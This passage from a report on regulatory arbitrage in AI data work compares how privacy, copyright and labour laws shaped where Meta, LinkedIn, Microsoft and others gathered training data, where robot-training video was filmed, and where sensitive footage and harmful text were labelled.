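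Threats like this make arbitrage harder to detect. If a government weakens its law before clients leave, the work stays, and a researcher who looks only at whether work moved will conclude that the law didn't matter. The lead limit in the battery-recycling case was easier to study because the United States tightened it and did not loosen it again when the work began to leave.

Kenya has weakened some protections for workers but added others. One of the six bills that Ruto signed in November 2026 requires employers to provide breastfeeding mothers with private rooms, reasonable breaks and flexible working arrangements. Employers in Kenya will bear those costs, and a client in California would notice them only if its vendor raised prices. The client would find it harder to ignore a ruling that it can itself be sued.

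## Do privacy and copyright laws change whose data is used for training?

Meta doesn't pay users for their Facebook and Instagram posts, so differences in price can't explain whose posts it uses. This makes the effect of privacy law easier to isolate than the effect of labour law on Meta's use of moderators in Nairobi, which lower wages could also explain.

### Why Europeans could object and Australians couldn't

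According to Information Age, Meta's global privacy policy director, Melinda Claybaugh, confirmed to a senator at an Australian Senate committee hearing on 11 September 2024 that Meta had taken the text and photos of every public post Australians had made on Facebook and Instagram since 2007, unless they had deliberately set them to private. Meta left out the accounts of under-18s but used pictures of children that adults had posted publicly. Lazzaro (2024), in *Australian lawmakers force Meta to admit only regulation will force it to*, adds that making an account private would not undo past use.

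Europeans could fill in a form to object, but Australians could not. Claybaugh told the senators that the European form was a response to "a very specific legal framework". One senator then suggested that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, made the difference, and Buckley reports in *Meta execs face call for EU-style AI opt out for Australians* that she answered "That's correct". Companies rarely explain regional differences so plainly, and Claybaugh had nothing to gain by admitting this one.

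The GDPR requires a company to have one of six legal bases for using personal data. Consent is the best known, but Meta relies on "legitimate interests". This basis lets a company use people's data without asking their permission, provided it has a lawful aim, needs the data to achieve it, and does not override those people's interests. They have a right to object. Australian privacy law contained no comparable general right, and parliament did not add one when it passed a first set of privacy reforms later in 2024.

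The GDPR applies to companies established in the European Union and to foreign companies that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. It applies wherever the computers are, so Meta could not have avoided it by training in Texas. A developer that finds the GDPR too costly has to leave out Europeans' data. In practice, regulators have more trouble enforcing it against companies with no European office. Several regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, which denies that they have authority over it. Meta can't easily deny their authority because its European headquarters is in Dublin.

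### How Meta came to use European posts

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads the EU's supervision of Meta. The commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) says that Meta presented its training plans in March 2024 and paused in June after the regulator raised concerns. Meta did so reluctantly, complaining in The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (2024) that without local information it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience". Meta also paused in the UK at the British regulator's request, but resumed there that autumn with a simpler objection form.

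The DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, for an opinion on AI training. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) claims that the opinion, issued in December 2024, "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". The DPC describes the opinion only as general criteria for judging whether companies comply. Meta then revised its plans, and the DPC lists improvements including clearer notices, an easier form, a longer notice period and better filtering of the data.

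A German consumer organisation sought an injunction to stop the training, but the Cologne Higher Regional Court refused it on 23 May 2025, four days before the start date, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Some public posts reveal a person's health or religion, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports the court's view that people who publicly post such facts about themselves must know that anyone can see them. The judges were less certain about posts that reveal such facts about other people. The decision let the training start, but because it came in summary proceedings, it did not finally settle whether the training was lawful.

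Not every regulator agreed. Hamburg's data protection commissioner opened urgent proceedings against Meta, according to Taylor Wessing, but dropped them within days. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, doubted in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* that training a model was compatible with the reasons people had shared their posts. It also warned that anyone who objected after May 2025 could stop only future use, because Meta can't withdraw data from a model it has already trained. The year's delay therefore gave European users a chance to object before Meta trained on their posts, while Australians found out only after Meta had used theirs.

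On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, citing poor information for users, obstacles to objecting and the use of children's data. The fine for disobeying was 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day, or just over $3 million a year. Meta could easily have paid that, so the fine alone probably doesn't explain why it complied. It also switched off its generative AI features in Brazil. The regulator lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and exclude under-18s' accounts.

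Brazilians obtained a right to object to the use of their data for training that Australians lacked, even though Brazil's income per head is about a sixth of Australia's. Brazil has a privacy law modelled largely on the GDPR and a regulator that was willing to enforce it.

Meta wanted public posts from both Australians and Europeans, and took the Australians' first because nobody stopped it. For about a year it therefore took more data from people with fewer rights. This looks like evidence of arbitrage, but Meta wasn't replacing European posts with Australian ones. It was already using all the public Australian posts, so it had no more to take when Europe was unavailable. Data is also harder to substitute than labour. A client can replace an annotator in Kenya with one in the Philippines, but Australian posts are a poor substitute for German ones if the model needs to understand German slang.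 Privacy law in this case delayed and reduced data collection without shifting demand elsewhere.

### LinkedIn, Microsoft and X

Other companies have also treated users differently by region.

| | Included early | Left out or withdrawn | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Australia, US | EU, UK, Brazil | UK and Brazil from autumn 2024, EU from May 2025 |
| LinkedIn | US | EU, UK, Switzerland, Canada, Hong Kong | All five from November 2025 |
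| Microsoft Copilot | US | EU, UK, Canada, Brazil, Nigeria and others | Six countries still excluded in December 2025 |
| X | US, EU | EU posts from May to August 2024 | Irish inquiry opened in April 2025 |

LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, acted much as Meta did. Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Returns to Training AI Models on EU and UK Users’ Data* (2025) says that LinkedIn kept training on American users' data while it paused training elsewhere for nearly a year. PCPD's *LinkedIn Will Commence Using Users’ Personal Data for Training Generative AI Models* (2025) told people in Hong Kong that the data used when training resumed would include detailed profile information and public posts.

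After the Irish Data Protection Commission intervened, LinkedIn agreed to train on fewer kinds of data from a shorter period and to filter out potentially sensitive material such as trade union content, according to the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025). The regulator saw no need to intervene further for the time being, but said it "has not approved, or found compliant" the training.

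These changes came from talks before launch. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes such supervision as voluntary, separate from formal inquiries, and meant to influence a product before the company processes any data. The approach depends on companies coming forward, but in 2024 X began training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts without waiting for such talks. The DPC took X to the Irish High Court that August. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected over the previous three months, and later made the promise permanent.

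Meta says that Google and OpenAI had both trained on Europeans' data before it did. Meta was defending its own plans at the time, but OpenAI did begin offering Europeans an objection form in 2023, after Italy's regulator had temporarily blocked ChatGPT over its use of their data. The same law therefore led some companies to pause and others to make corrections after they had already used the data.

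At Meta and LinkedIn, the users with the weakest protection lived in rich countries. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and both companies trained their models on Americans' data first. This is almost the reverse of the market for feedback labour, where critics worry about workers in Nairobi and Manila.

Microsoft's chatbot Copilot complicates the pattern. In *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, Microsoft announced that it would start training on consumers' data, except in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Office Watch's *Is Microsoft using your data to train Copilot AI* gives a longer list of exclusions, which adds the UK, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil, China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam. By December 2025, Microsoft had removed the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Canada from the list, so Germans'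 data was used for training unless they opted out, while Nigerians' data was still excluded.

Microsoft says only that it is expanding gradually and wants to comply with local privacy laws. Nigeria and Vietnam have both tightened their rules in recent years. They may also be less profitable markets, where a company would gain little by paying lawyers to work out what the law allows. The six-country list covers an older version of the Copilot app, which Microsoft began replacing in August 2026.

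India, Kenya and the Philippines were not on either list, so Microsoft appears to have left itself free to use data from those countries too. A country's wealth is therefore a poor guide to whether its data was excluded or left available for training.

### Meta records its own employees

In April 2026 Meta's Model Capability Initiative (MCI) began recording mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on American employees' work computers to train AI models. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, quotes Meta's explanation that AI agents "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. Models could write code but still had trouble with dropdown menus.

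The median Meta employee earned more than $400,000 in 2024, and Meta could have hired people in India or Nigeria to click through menus for a tiny fraction of that. But those people would have performed set tasks, while Meta's employees were doing their real jobs. Meta's employees also had little legal means of refusing, because American workers have few protections against surveillance by their employers. At first, Meta gave its staff no way to opt out.

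*Meta's employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (The Next Web, 2026) attributes the exemption of European employees to the GDPR. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Meta installed the tool only in the United States and so also exempted its staff in Asia and Latin America, where the GDPR generally doesn't apply. A company might start a trial at its headquarters for convenience.

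The exemption also had a gap. Allwork.Space's *Meta's AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026) reports that in late May Reuters obtained a document in which Meta told staff that MCI would capture emails and chats sent to American colleagues from anywhere in the world. A message from Dublin could therefore end up in the training data because its recipient was in California. Meta also said it would separate the data from employees' identities, so it could not find or delete one person's records. The GDPR normally gives people the right to have this done.

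The privacy group NOYB argued that Europeans had written these messages to do their jobs, and that feeding them into a model was incompatible with that purpose. Meta replied that the tool was installed only on American employees' devices and focused on how people use computers, not what is on their screens. It told the DPC that EU employees' data did not fall within the tool's "primary purpose". That phrase leaves open what happens to data the tool collects incidentally, which the GDPR also covers. At the start of June, the DPC had not opened a formal investigation.

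Meta paused MCI on 22 June for a different reason, after discovering that sensitive data was open to everyone at the company. The data reportedly included private conversations and performance data (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). A spokesperson said there was no sign so far of improper access (TechNews, 2026, *Meta 追蹤員工計畫驚傳內洩隱私資料，緊急關閉並展開調查*).

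Meta had already conceded a little to American employees in June, when it let them switch off the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Opponents considered this far too little, and more than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap the programme. By mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta would make participation optional if it brought MCI back. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings.

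American employees were thus promised a choice, although no privacy law required one. They had leverage that most data workers lack because they are expensive to replace and could organise inside the company. The engineer who found the security fault also worked at the company.

### Copyright depends on where the copying happens

The GDPR protects people in Europe wherever their data is processed, but whether a copy is lawful under copyright generally depends on the law of the country where it is made. If a developer copies a Berlin novelist's book onto a computer in Tokyo, Japanese law applies to that copy. A developer could therefore keep using the same books and reduce its legal risk by moving its computers, much as American firms moved battery recycling to Mexico.

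Countries differ considerably in what they allow.

| | Copying for commercial AI training |
|---|---|
| Japan | Lawful since 2019, unless it unreasonably harms the copyright owner |
| Singapore | Lawful since 2021 if the developer has lawful access to the work |
| European Union | Lawful unless the owner has opted out |
| United States | Depends on "fair use", which courts judge case by case |
| United Kingdom | Generally needs permission, since the exception covers only non-commercial research |
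| Australia | Generally needs permission |

Japan's copyright exception covers copying for purposes such as data analysis, where nobody is reading or enjoying the work. Singapore's goes further in one respect, because a copyright owner can't remove it by contract. Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026) quotes the Australian government's assurance to creators that it is not considering such an exception. Australian privacy law let Meta use a family's public photos without offering them a way to object, but the country's copyright law would normally require a developer in Sydney to get permission before copying a novel.

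*Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the English High Court decided in November 2025, shows how much the place of copying can matter. Getty accused Stability, a London company, of copying millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. It argued instead that the finished model was an unlawful copy that Stability had imported into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible could count as an unlawful copy, but rejected the claim because this model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only on a narrow point about trademarks.

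Stability, a London company, thus escaped British copyright liability for its training because it had used computers abroad. It may have gone abroad for other reasons, since it rented its computing power and the largest cloud providers have much of their capacity in the United States. The dispute continues in California, where Getty is suing Stability.

A week later a court in Munich reached nearly the opposite conclusion about what a model contains. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple requests. The court found that the models had memorised the lyrics, that the memorised text was a copy, and that Germany's exception for data mining did not cover it. It also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in the chatbot's answers.

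The disagreement over whether a model contains copies of the works matters for arbitrage. If it does, a developer can face German law when it runs the model in Germany, even if it trained the model in Japan. If it doesn't, training in Japan avoids most of the risk, except when the model's answers repeat a work. The evidence in the two cases also differed, since GEMA could show the model reproducing lyrics almost word for word. Both judgments were open to appeal.

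German law is less strict about gathering training data. LAION, a German non-profit, compiles lists of captioned images for AI training, and Stability used them to train Stable Diffusion. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION over its use of one of his photographs, but the Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled against him in December 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A developer may therefore not have to leave Germany to build a dataset, though a commercial company would have to respect valid opt-outs that a research organisation may be able to ignore.

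The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including honouring copyright owners' opt-outs. According to a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, this applies wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage from lower copyright standards abroad. Like the GDPR, the Act reaches foreign companies by setting conditions for access to the European market.

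The EU AI Act's reach over training done abroad is disputed. Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding, and the Act doesn't make a copy lawfully made in Tokyo an infringement under German law. The European Commission can enforce the Act's requirement that developers have a copyright policy, but the Act gives copyright holders no new claim for damages. Most leading American developers signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply. Meta refused, so it must show its compliance in another way.

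### Has training moved because of copyright?

There is no good public evidence that a developer has moved its training to another country because of copyright law. Japan and Singapore changed their laws years ago, so researchers should have been able to measure any effect by now. But the biggest training runs also need enormous numbers of chips, plenty of electricity and specialised staff, and Singapore in particular has little spare land or power. OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in 2024, but Japan is also a large market, and a sales and research office is not evidence that OpenAI trains models there.

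American developers have mostly stayed in the United States despite expensive lawsuits. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that its collection of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Buying the books would have been far cheaper than that, and cheaper than moving its training to Japan. Copyright can therefore cost a developer a lot without giving it much reason to move.

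Weaker evidence suggests that copyright affects how much copying people do. Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé compared academic publications across countries and found that data mining made up a smaller share of research where scholars needed the copyright owners' consent. University researchers can't usually move to another country for one project, so this is evidence that strict law discourages data mining, not that it sends the work abroad. AI companies can more easily rent computers in another country.

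Governments act as though training might move abroad. In December 2024 the British government argued that uncertainty about copyright was discouraging investment in AI, and proposed letting developers copy works unless the owners opted out. Musicians and publishers objected strongly. The government's argument resembles Ruto's case for the outsourcing bill and has the same weakness as evidence, because companies that want a looser law have an incentive to suggest they might otherwise leave.

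A developer might also copy the data in one country and train the model in another. Downloading and cleaning millions of books takes far fewer chips than training a large model, so a company could do that part in Singapore. But training needs the text as well, and sending the cleaned books to a data centre in Virginia makes another copy there, which is subject to American law. To get the full benefit of Singapore's exception, the developer would have to train in Singapore too.

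## Who is recorded for training data, and who views the recordings?

Robot developers have to commission first-person video of people working with their hands, known as egocentric data, because there is no existing collection comparable to the books and posts that AI developers copy. Software tracks the hands in each video, and the robot's model learns to connect what the camera shows with the movement that comes next. Yang reports in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that NVIDIA found adding more than 20,000 hours of first-person video improved success at tasks such as rolling T-shirts and unscrewing bottle caps by over 50 percent.

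Often one person records the footage and another views it. In 2026 reporters found Indian factory workers who didn't know why they were wearing cameras. Other reporters found Kenyans whose job was to label intimate footage from strangers' smart glasses.

### Cameras in Indian factories

In late March and early April 2026, tailors and packers at two garment companies near Delhi wore head cameras during their shifts. The cameras came from Egolab, a start-up that two Indian teenagers had founded in January and sold to the American company Build AI in March. The Indian news site Scroll identified one of the factories as belonging to Pearl Global, a large clothing exporter. Egolab's sales documents list Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Figure AI as companies that such data is for, but don't show that any of them bought the footage.

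openDemocracy interviewed 20 workers from the two companies for an investigation that The Wire republished. At the smaller one, Pearl Apparel, personnel staff told the tailors that customers would see the quality of their work and place more orders, which would lead to pay rises. A supervisor at Pearl Global said the cameras were for "training" but didn't specify whose. Other Pearl Global workers told Scroll that the visitors who handed out the cameras wanted to know how the workers spent their time. Some tailors at Pearl Apparel opened the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips with sound.

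Twenty people are a small sample, and those with a complaint may have been more willing to talk. But managers at both companies also said nobody had told them what the footage was for, so they could not have explained it properly.

The workers received a carton of mango drink. One tailor at Pearl Global was earning 18,500 rupees a month (about $195) after a pay rise in April. The factories were offered a free "labour efficiency report" based on the same footage. Egolab's sample report listed workers as idle for 2.2 hours a day, with 51 percent of that time spent socialising. GoodElectronics, summarising a Guardian investigation, reports that other collectors paid factories to take part, while the workers got nothing extra.

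Egolab's documents describe the workers as volunteers who can withdraw at any time. When Scroll asked about consent at Pearl Global, Egolab's head of business operations said the company had obtained it and "did it in our own way", but did not explain how. Neither garment company answered reporters' questions. The headsets grew hot and workers kept taking them off. A manager at Pearl Apparel said that nobody wore one for a full eight hours. The trials ended after about two weeks, around the time of a wave of strikes over pay.

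Objectways, a data company with offices in India and the United States, films workers at a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes one of them, Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons for $90 a month. She had worn a camera three times when the reporter told her what it was for.

Some collectors tell people what the recordings are for. Kava (2026), in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, found that the San Francisco staffing company Instawork had told shopkeepers the recordings would train robots, and had told some that the robots might do their jobs one day. It offered them 300 rupees an hour but put nothing in writing, and within days most were getting 200. Instawork replied that rates vary, people see the rate before accepting work, and they can ask it to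 delete their data. None of the workers Kava interviewed had heard of a deletion process.

### India's privacy law arrives in stages

Egolab also claimed in April 2026 to comply with India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, but most of the Act's privacy provisions, including those on consent, don't take effect until mid-2027, according to The Wire. Parliament passed the Act in 2023, and the government began to bring it into force only in November 2025, starting with the provisions that create a regulator. At the time of Egolab's claim, the Act therefore placed few restrictions on filming workers without asking them. Older rules on sensitive data cover biometrics used to identify someone, but a video of a person sewing doesn't easily fit that description.

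The Act may not settle the matter even in 2027. Narendran, writing as a lawyer, argues in *Indians training robots who may take over* that such recording is mostly legal under the Act because blurring faces leaves only hands and motion, which are not personal data. Pasi (2026) separates the filming from the finished dataset in *Egocentric Data Collection and India's Governance Gap*. The dataset may well be anonymous, but the raw footage has an ID that links it to a worker.

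Pasi's argument is more convincing for the filming itself. At Pearl Global, the visitors wrote down each camera's serial number next to the worker's factory ID. Egolab's sample report also compared the "best worker" with the "worst worker", which requires footage that can be linked to individual workers. On Pasi's view, the Act would require Egolab to tell workers what it was collecting and why, even if it blurred every face before selling the videos.

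Employers could still be excused from asking for consent under Section 7(i), an exemption that lets them use personal data "for the purposes of employment" or to protect themselves from loss. Pasi thinks that a productivity report could plausibly qualify but that selling the footage to robotics companies would not. Egolab's offer combined both uses in a single recording, so a factory owner could defend the camera as ordinary supervision while someone else sold the footage.

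### Would the same recording be lawful in an EU factory?

As the workers describe it, the data collection almost certainly does not comply with the GDPR, which requires whoever collects personal data to say who they are, what they want the data for and who will receive it. A false or missing explanation breaks that rule, whatever happens to the footage afterwards.

The collector would also need a legal basis. Consent counts only if people can freely refuse, and European regulators generally doubt that employees can refuse their employer. The other likely basis is legitimate interests, which Meta uses to train on public posts, but the collector would struggle to show that it needed footage of unwilling workers when it could pay volunteers. Systematic monitoring of employees normally also requires a written risk assessment. In Germany, the works council would have to agree before the employer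 introduced cameras that could monitor performance.

Regulators do enforce these rules. In December 2024 the French authority fined a small property company €40,000 for constantly filming its staff with sound and using software to measure their inactivity. Egolab offered Indian factories something similar.

A European factory could probably host similar filming if workers knew its purpose, were paid separately for it and could refuse without consequences. Complying with the law would add the cost of asking workers and paying those who agree, a cost Egolab avoided.

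### What footage costs in richer countries

Collectors also buy egocentric data in the United States, where they pay much more than in India. In Los Angeles, Instawork paid $80 for two hours of footage of people doing chores, according to The Star's *Why people in LA are strapping cameras to their bodies* (2026). The vendor Claru (2026) advertised similar work for Americans at $15 an hour. Objectways pays home recorders in India 250 rupees an hour, according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). That is about $2.63 at the table's exchange rate of about 95 rupees to the dollar.

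| Collector | Who records | Payment per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Instawork | People at home in Los Angeles | $40 |
| Claru | People at home in the United States | $15 |
| Instawork | Market traders in Bengaluru | $3.20, later $2.10 |
| Objectways | People at home in India | $2.60 |
| Egolab | Garment workers near Delhi | Nothing but a drink |

The Los Angeles rate is for finished footage, and people there complained that rejected videos and interruptions made the work take longer. Even so, Instawork pays many times more in Los Angeles than in Bengaluru. But in both cities it pays a little over twice a low local wage, as one would expect from labour-cost arbitrage. The minimum wage in Los Angeles is about $18 an hour, and a tailor on 18,500 rupees a month earns roughly 90 rupees an hour.

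American footage sells despite its higher price because robots have to work in their owners' homes, and brooms and kitchens differ between countries. About 90 percent of Objectways' customers are in the United States, and its founder told Yang that some customers will pay for American recorders, who cost up to three times as much as Indian or Vietnamese ones. An Objectways employee told NPR that a robot trained to grip India's steel plates might smash American ceramic ones.

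Americans aren't always paid in money for being recorded either. A writer for The Free Press had a Brooklyn flat cleaned for free by two people with cameras in their hats, and the footage went to an AI lab. In India, the home-services company Pronto ran a pilot in which its workers wore cameras in customers' homes. Pasi notes that Pronto's consent rules focused on the customer and largely ignored the worker wearing the camera. India's technology ministry is examining the practice.

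### Why collectors film in India

Low wages explain less than one might expect about where factory footage is recorded. The factory already pays the tailor to sew, so a collector who gives the tailor nothing saves no more on wages in Gurugram than in Ohio. The collector needs only equipment, staff to hand it out and something to offer the factory owner. The vendor Asimov invites businesses "anywhere in the world" to take part and says many partners cover their workers' entire salaries this way. If that is true, those employers receive at least as much for the footage as they pay in wages, and they keep the money.

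Such footage is cheap because nobody has to bargain with the worker. Weak privacy law and the difficulty of refusing a supervisor when jobs are scarce both contribute to this. This is better evidence of regulatory arbitrage than anything in the market for home videos. But American privacy law is also weak enough that Meta could record its employees' computers, so a collector looking only for permissive law could film in many American factories.

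The size of the workforce is a more obvious reason to choose India. Around 45 million people work in its textile industry, according to Scroll, while the United States makes few of its own clothes. A company that wants thousands of hours of sewing recordings has to go where many people sew for a living. NPR attributes India's appeal to its large population, relatively low wages and openness to new technology, and Kava adds limited regulatory oversight.

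A better test will come when the consent rules take effect in 2027. Collectors might begin paying workers, or they might leave for another country with a large garment industry, which would look like arbitrage. Narendran argues that a different rule, requiring companies to keep such data in India, would simply lead them to film in Kenya, Ethiopia or Bangladesh. But Kenya has had a privacy law since 2019, so a company that moved there to avoid asking for consent would gain little on paper.

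### Worldcoin's iris scans

Kenya had already used that law against Worldcoin, an American company now called World and co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The company photographs people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb to prove that each account belongs to a different person. By early 2022 it had scanned about 450,000 people in 24 countries, 14 of them developing countries, as MIT Technology Review reported at the time. The company also used images of people who signed up during these trials to train its recognition software.

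When Worldcoin fully launched in July 2023, it offered Kenyans about $50 in cryptocurrency to have their irises scanned, roughly two-fifths of a month's pay at the Kenyan minimum wage. More than 350,000 signed up before the government suspended the scans in early August. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that the company had not properly assessed the privacy risks and that consent obtained with cryptocurrency was invalid. The court gave the company seven days to delete Kenyans' biometric data under the regulator's supervision.

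Richer countries reached similar conclusions, mostly after Kenya's suspension. Spain and Portugal temporarily stopped the scans in March 2024, and Hong Kong ordered the company to stop in May. In December 2024 the Bavarian regulator, which supervises the company in the EU, ordered it to let people have their iris data deleted. Brazil banned payment for scans in January 2025, saying that money could distort consent.

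Kenya's privacy protections were therefore not obviously weak, although its regulator told the company to stop in May 2023 and failed to prevent the launch. Poverty made the offer more tempting there, as it would have under any privacy law. The law had a clearer effect in the United States, where people could have their eyes scanned in 2023 but could not receive the tokens, because the company was worried about American financial regulation.

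### From smart glasses to Nairobi

Meta's smart glasses, which it makes with the owner of Ray-Ban, send recordings in the other direction. The glasses have a camera, microphones and an AI assistant that can describe what the wearer is looking at. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. To improve the assistant, people label objects in the recordings and check its answers, and some of those people worked for Sama in Nairobi.

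On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published interviews with Sama workers who had seen clips of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* describes one clip in which a man left his glasses on a bedside table and his wife came in and undressed. Other clips showed bank cards. One worker said that wearers probably did not realise they were recording. Sama's workers had signed strict confidentiality agreements, and they told the reporters that they could lose their jobs for asking questions.

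Meta says that it filters the data to protect privacy before contractors see it. According to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*, former employees confirmed that software blurs faces automatically, but one said it sometimes misses them, especially in poor light. Both accounts can be true, because even a filter that worked on 99 clips out of 100 would leave many people recognisable across hundreds of thousands of clips.

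How far wearers agreed to this is also disputed. *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) describes the footage as coming from people who opted in to sharing data for AI training. The Decoder points out that the assistant has to process images and speech to work, and that wearers can't turn this off. In either case, the wife in the bedroom had not agreed to any of it.

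### What the GDPR requires before data goes to Kenya

The published interviews don't establish how much of the footage came from Europe. For any that did, Meta's Irish subsidiary is responsible under the GDPR, and it would have to take these steps:

1. **Find a legal basis for using the footage.** Images that reveal someone's health or sex life need a stricter justification, usually explicit consent. If Meta has no right to train on a recording, no contract with Sama can provide one.
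2. **Tell people.** Meta must explain that other companies may receive the data and that it may leave the EU.
3. **Sign a contract with the vendor.** Sama may use the footage only on Meta's instructions, must keep it secure and confidential, and must delete or return it at the end.
4. **Find a ground for the transfer.** The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects data about as well as the EU does. Kenya had none when the story broke, although talks had begun in May 2024. Meta could instead use the Commission's standard contractual clauses, a fixed text that binds the vendor to European standards and that the people in the footage can enforce.
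5. **Check that the clauses will work.** Meta must examine whether Kenyan law and practice would let Sama keep its promises, for example if the police demanded the recordings. If not, Meta must add protection or stop the transfer. Encryption would help little here, because an annotator has to see the picture.

Keeping the files on a server in Dublin would not avoid the last two steps, because letting someone in Nairobi open them also counts as a transfer. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million in a case about staff in China who had remote access to Europeans' data. Meta might also send the footage to California first. The EU accepts transfers to American companies that join a special scheme, but those companies must have a binding contract with anyone they pass the data to.

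The GDPR makes it harder for Meta to have European footage labelled in Nairobi than in Dublin, where it could skip the steps required to transfer data to Kenya. Privacy law is therefore a reason not to choose Kenya for this footage, and Sama's low wages explain Meta's choice much better. Meta could also have chosen Kenya because it expected fewer complaints or less scrutiny there, but the published evidence doesn't show this.

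No comparable transfer rule applies to American footage. Kenya's privacy law is stricter on paper than American federal law, so moving that footage to Nairobi did not put it under weaker rules.

### Meta ends the contract

Meta ended the contract less than two months after the Swedish report, and on 16 April Sama announced the 1,108 redundancies. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people* reports that the workers had six days' notice. Kenyan law generally entitles redundant employees to a month's notice or a month's wages in place of notice.

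Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, but would not say which ones. Sama said it had not heard of any such failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of punishing the workers for speaking out and of enforcing "standards of secrecy". The timing is consistent with his account, but also with Meta having just learned that Sama could not keep customers' recordings confidential. Meta may also have needed fewer annotators, because its newer labelling systems let a model propose outlines for people to correct.

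The end of the contract is weak evidence of regulatory arbitrage, because no change in Kenyan law came just before it. It would be stronger evidence if Meta had moved the labelling to a country where workers or privacy regulators had less power, but it is not clear where the labelling went.

### The investigations and lawsuits

Britain's privacy regulator wrote to Meta in early March to ask how it handled the recordings, and Kenya's opened an investigation. Neither appears to have published findings. Hamburg's regulator examined the glasses themselves and published its report on 10 September. *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (Rijo, 2026) says the regulator found that bystanders often can't see the recording light, and that Meta generally has no legal basis for training AI on their faces or voices. The regulator also held wearers responsible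 for getting bystanders' permission. If Hamburg is right, much of this footage fails at the first of the GDPR's steps, and labelling it in Hamburg would be just as unlawful. But Ireland's regulator is the lead supervisor of Meta, and the Hamburg report is not a court ruling.

Germany's national federation of consumer organisations announced on 24 November that it would take legal action against Meta and the makers of Ray-Ban. The federation objects that their smart glasses can record people unnoticed, according to Jamaica Observer's *Ray-Ban, Meta face legal action over smart glasses’ discreet recording capabilities* (2026).

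The main American case began on 4 March, when two customers, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu, filed a class action against Meta and Luxottica of America. They allege that the companies promised privacy while sending videos to a Kenyan subcontractor. Meta can cite its terms of service, which mention that people may review conversations with the assistant. On 31 August the plaintiffs added bystanders to the case. The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026) notes that courts have been cautious about privacy claims from people who never bought or used the product. More than 70 other people had sued by mid-September, according to The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026). The allegations remain unproven.

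The American class action relies heavily on what Meta advertised. A company that had plainly told its customers that contractors in Nairobi might watch their videos would be much harder to sue in the United States, though in Europe it would still have to meet every legal requirement for transferring the data. Kenya's privacy law applies to companies that process data in Kenya, wherever the people in the recordings live, so in theory someone filmed in a bedroom in Ohio could complain to the regulator in Nairobi.

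## Where is red-teaming and the labelling of harmful content done?

In late 2021, long before the smart-glasses contract, Sama's staff in Nairobi began labelling text about violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI so that a filter could learn to recognise it. Unlike red-teamers, they read passages that already existed. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls red-teaming "interactional labor" because red-teamers help to create the material they have to read.

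Red-teaming is also the more prestigious job, at least when experts do it. One might therefore expect developers to keep red-teaming in rich countries and send the repeated reading of harmful content to places where wages are low and injured workers are less likely to win compensation.

### OpenAI's contract with Sama

*Time* revealed OpenAI's contract with Sama in January 2023, in an investigation excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023). OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages in November 2021, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. According to the longer extract that Nexa Center posted, OpenAI wanted labelled examples to train a detector that would check ChatGPT's answers before users saw them and could also remove such text from the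 training data of later models.

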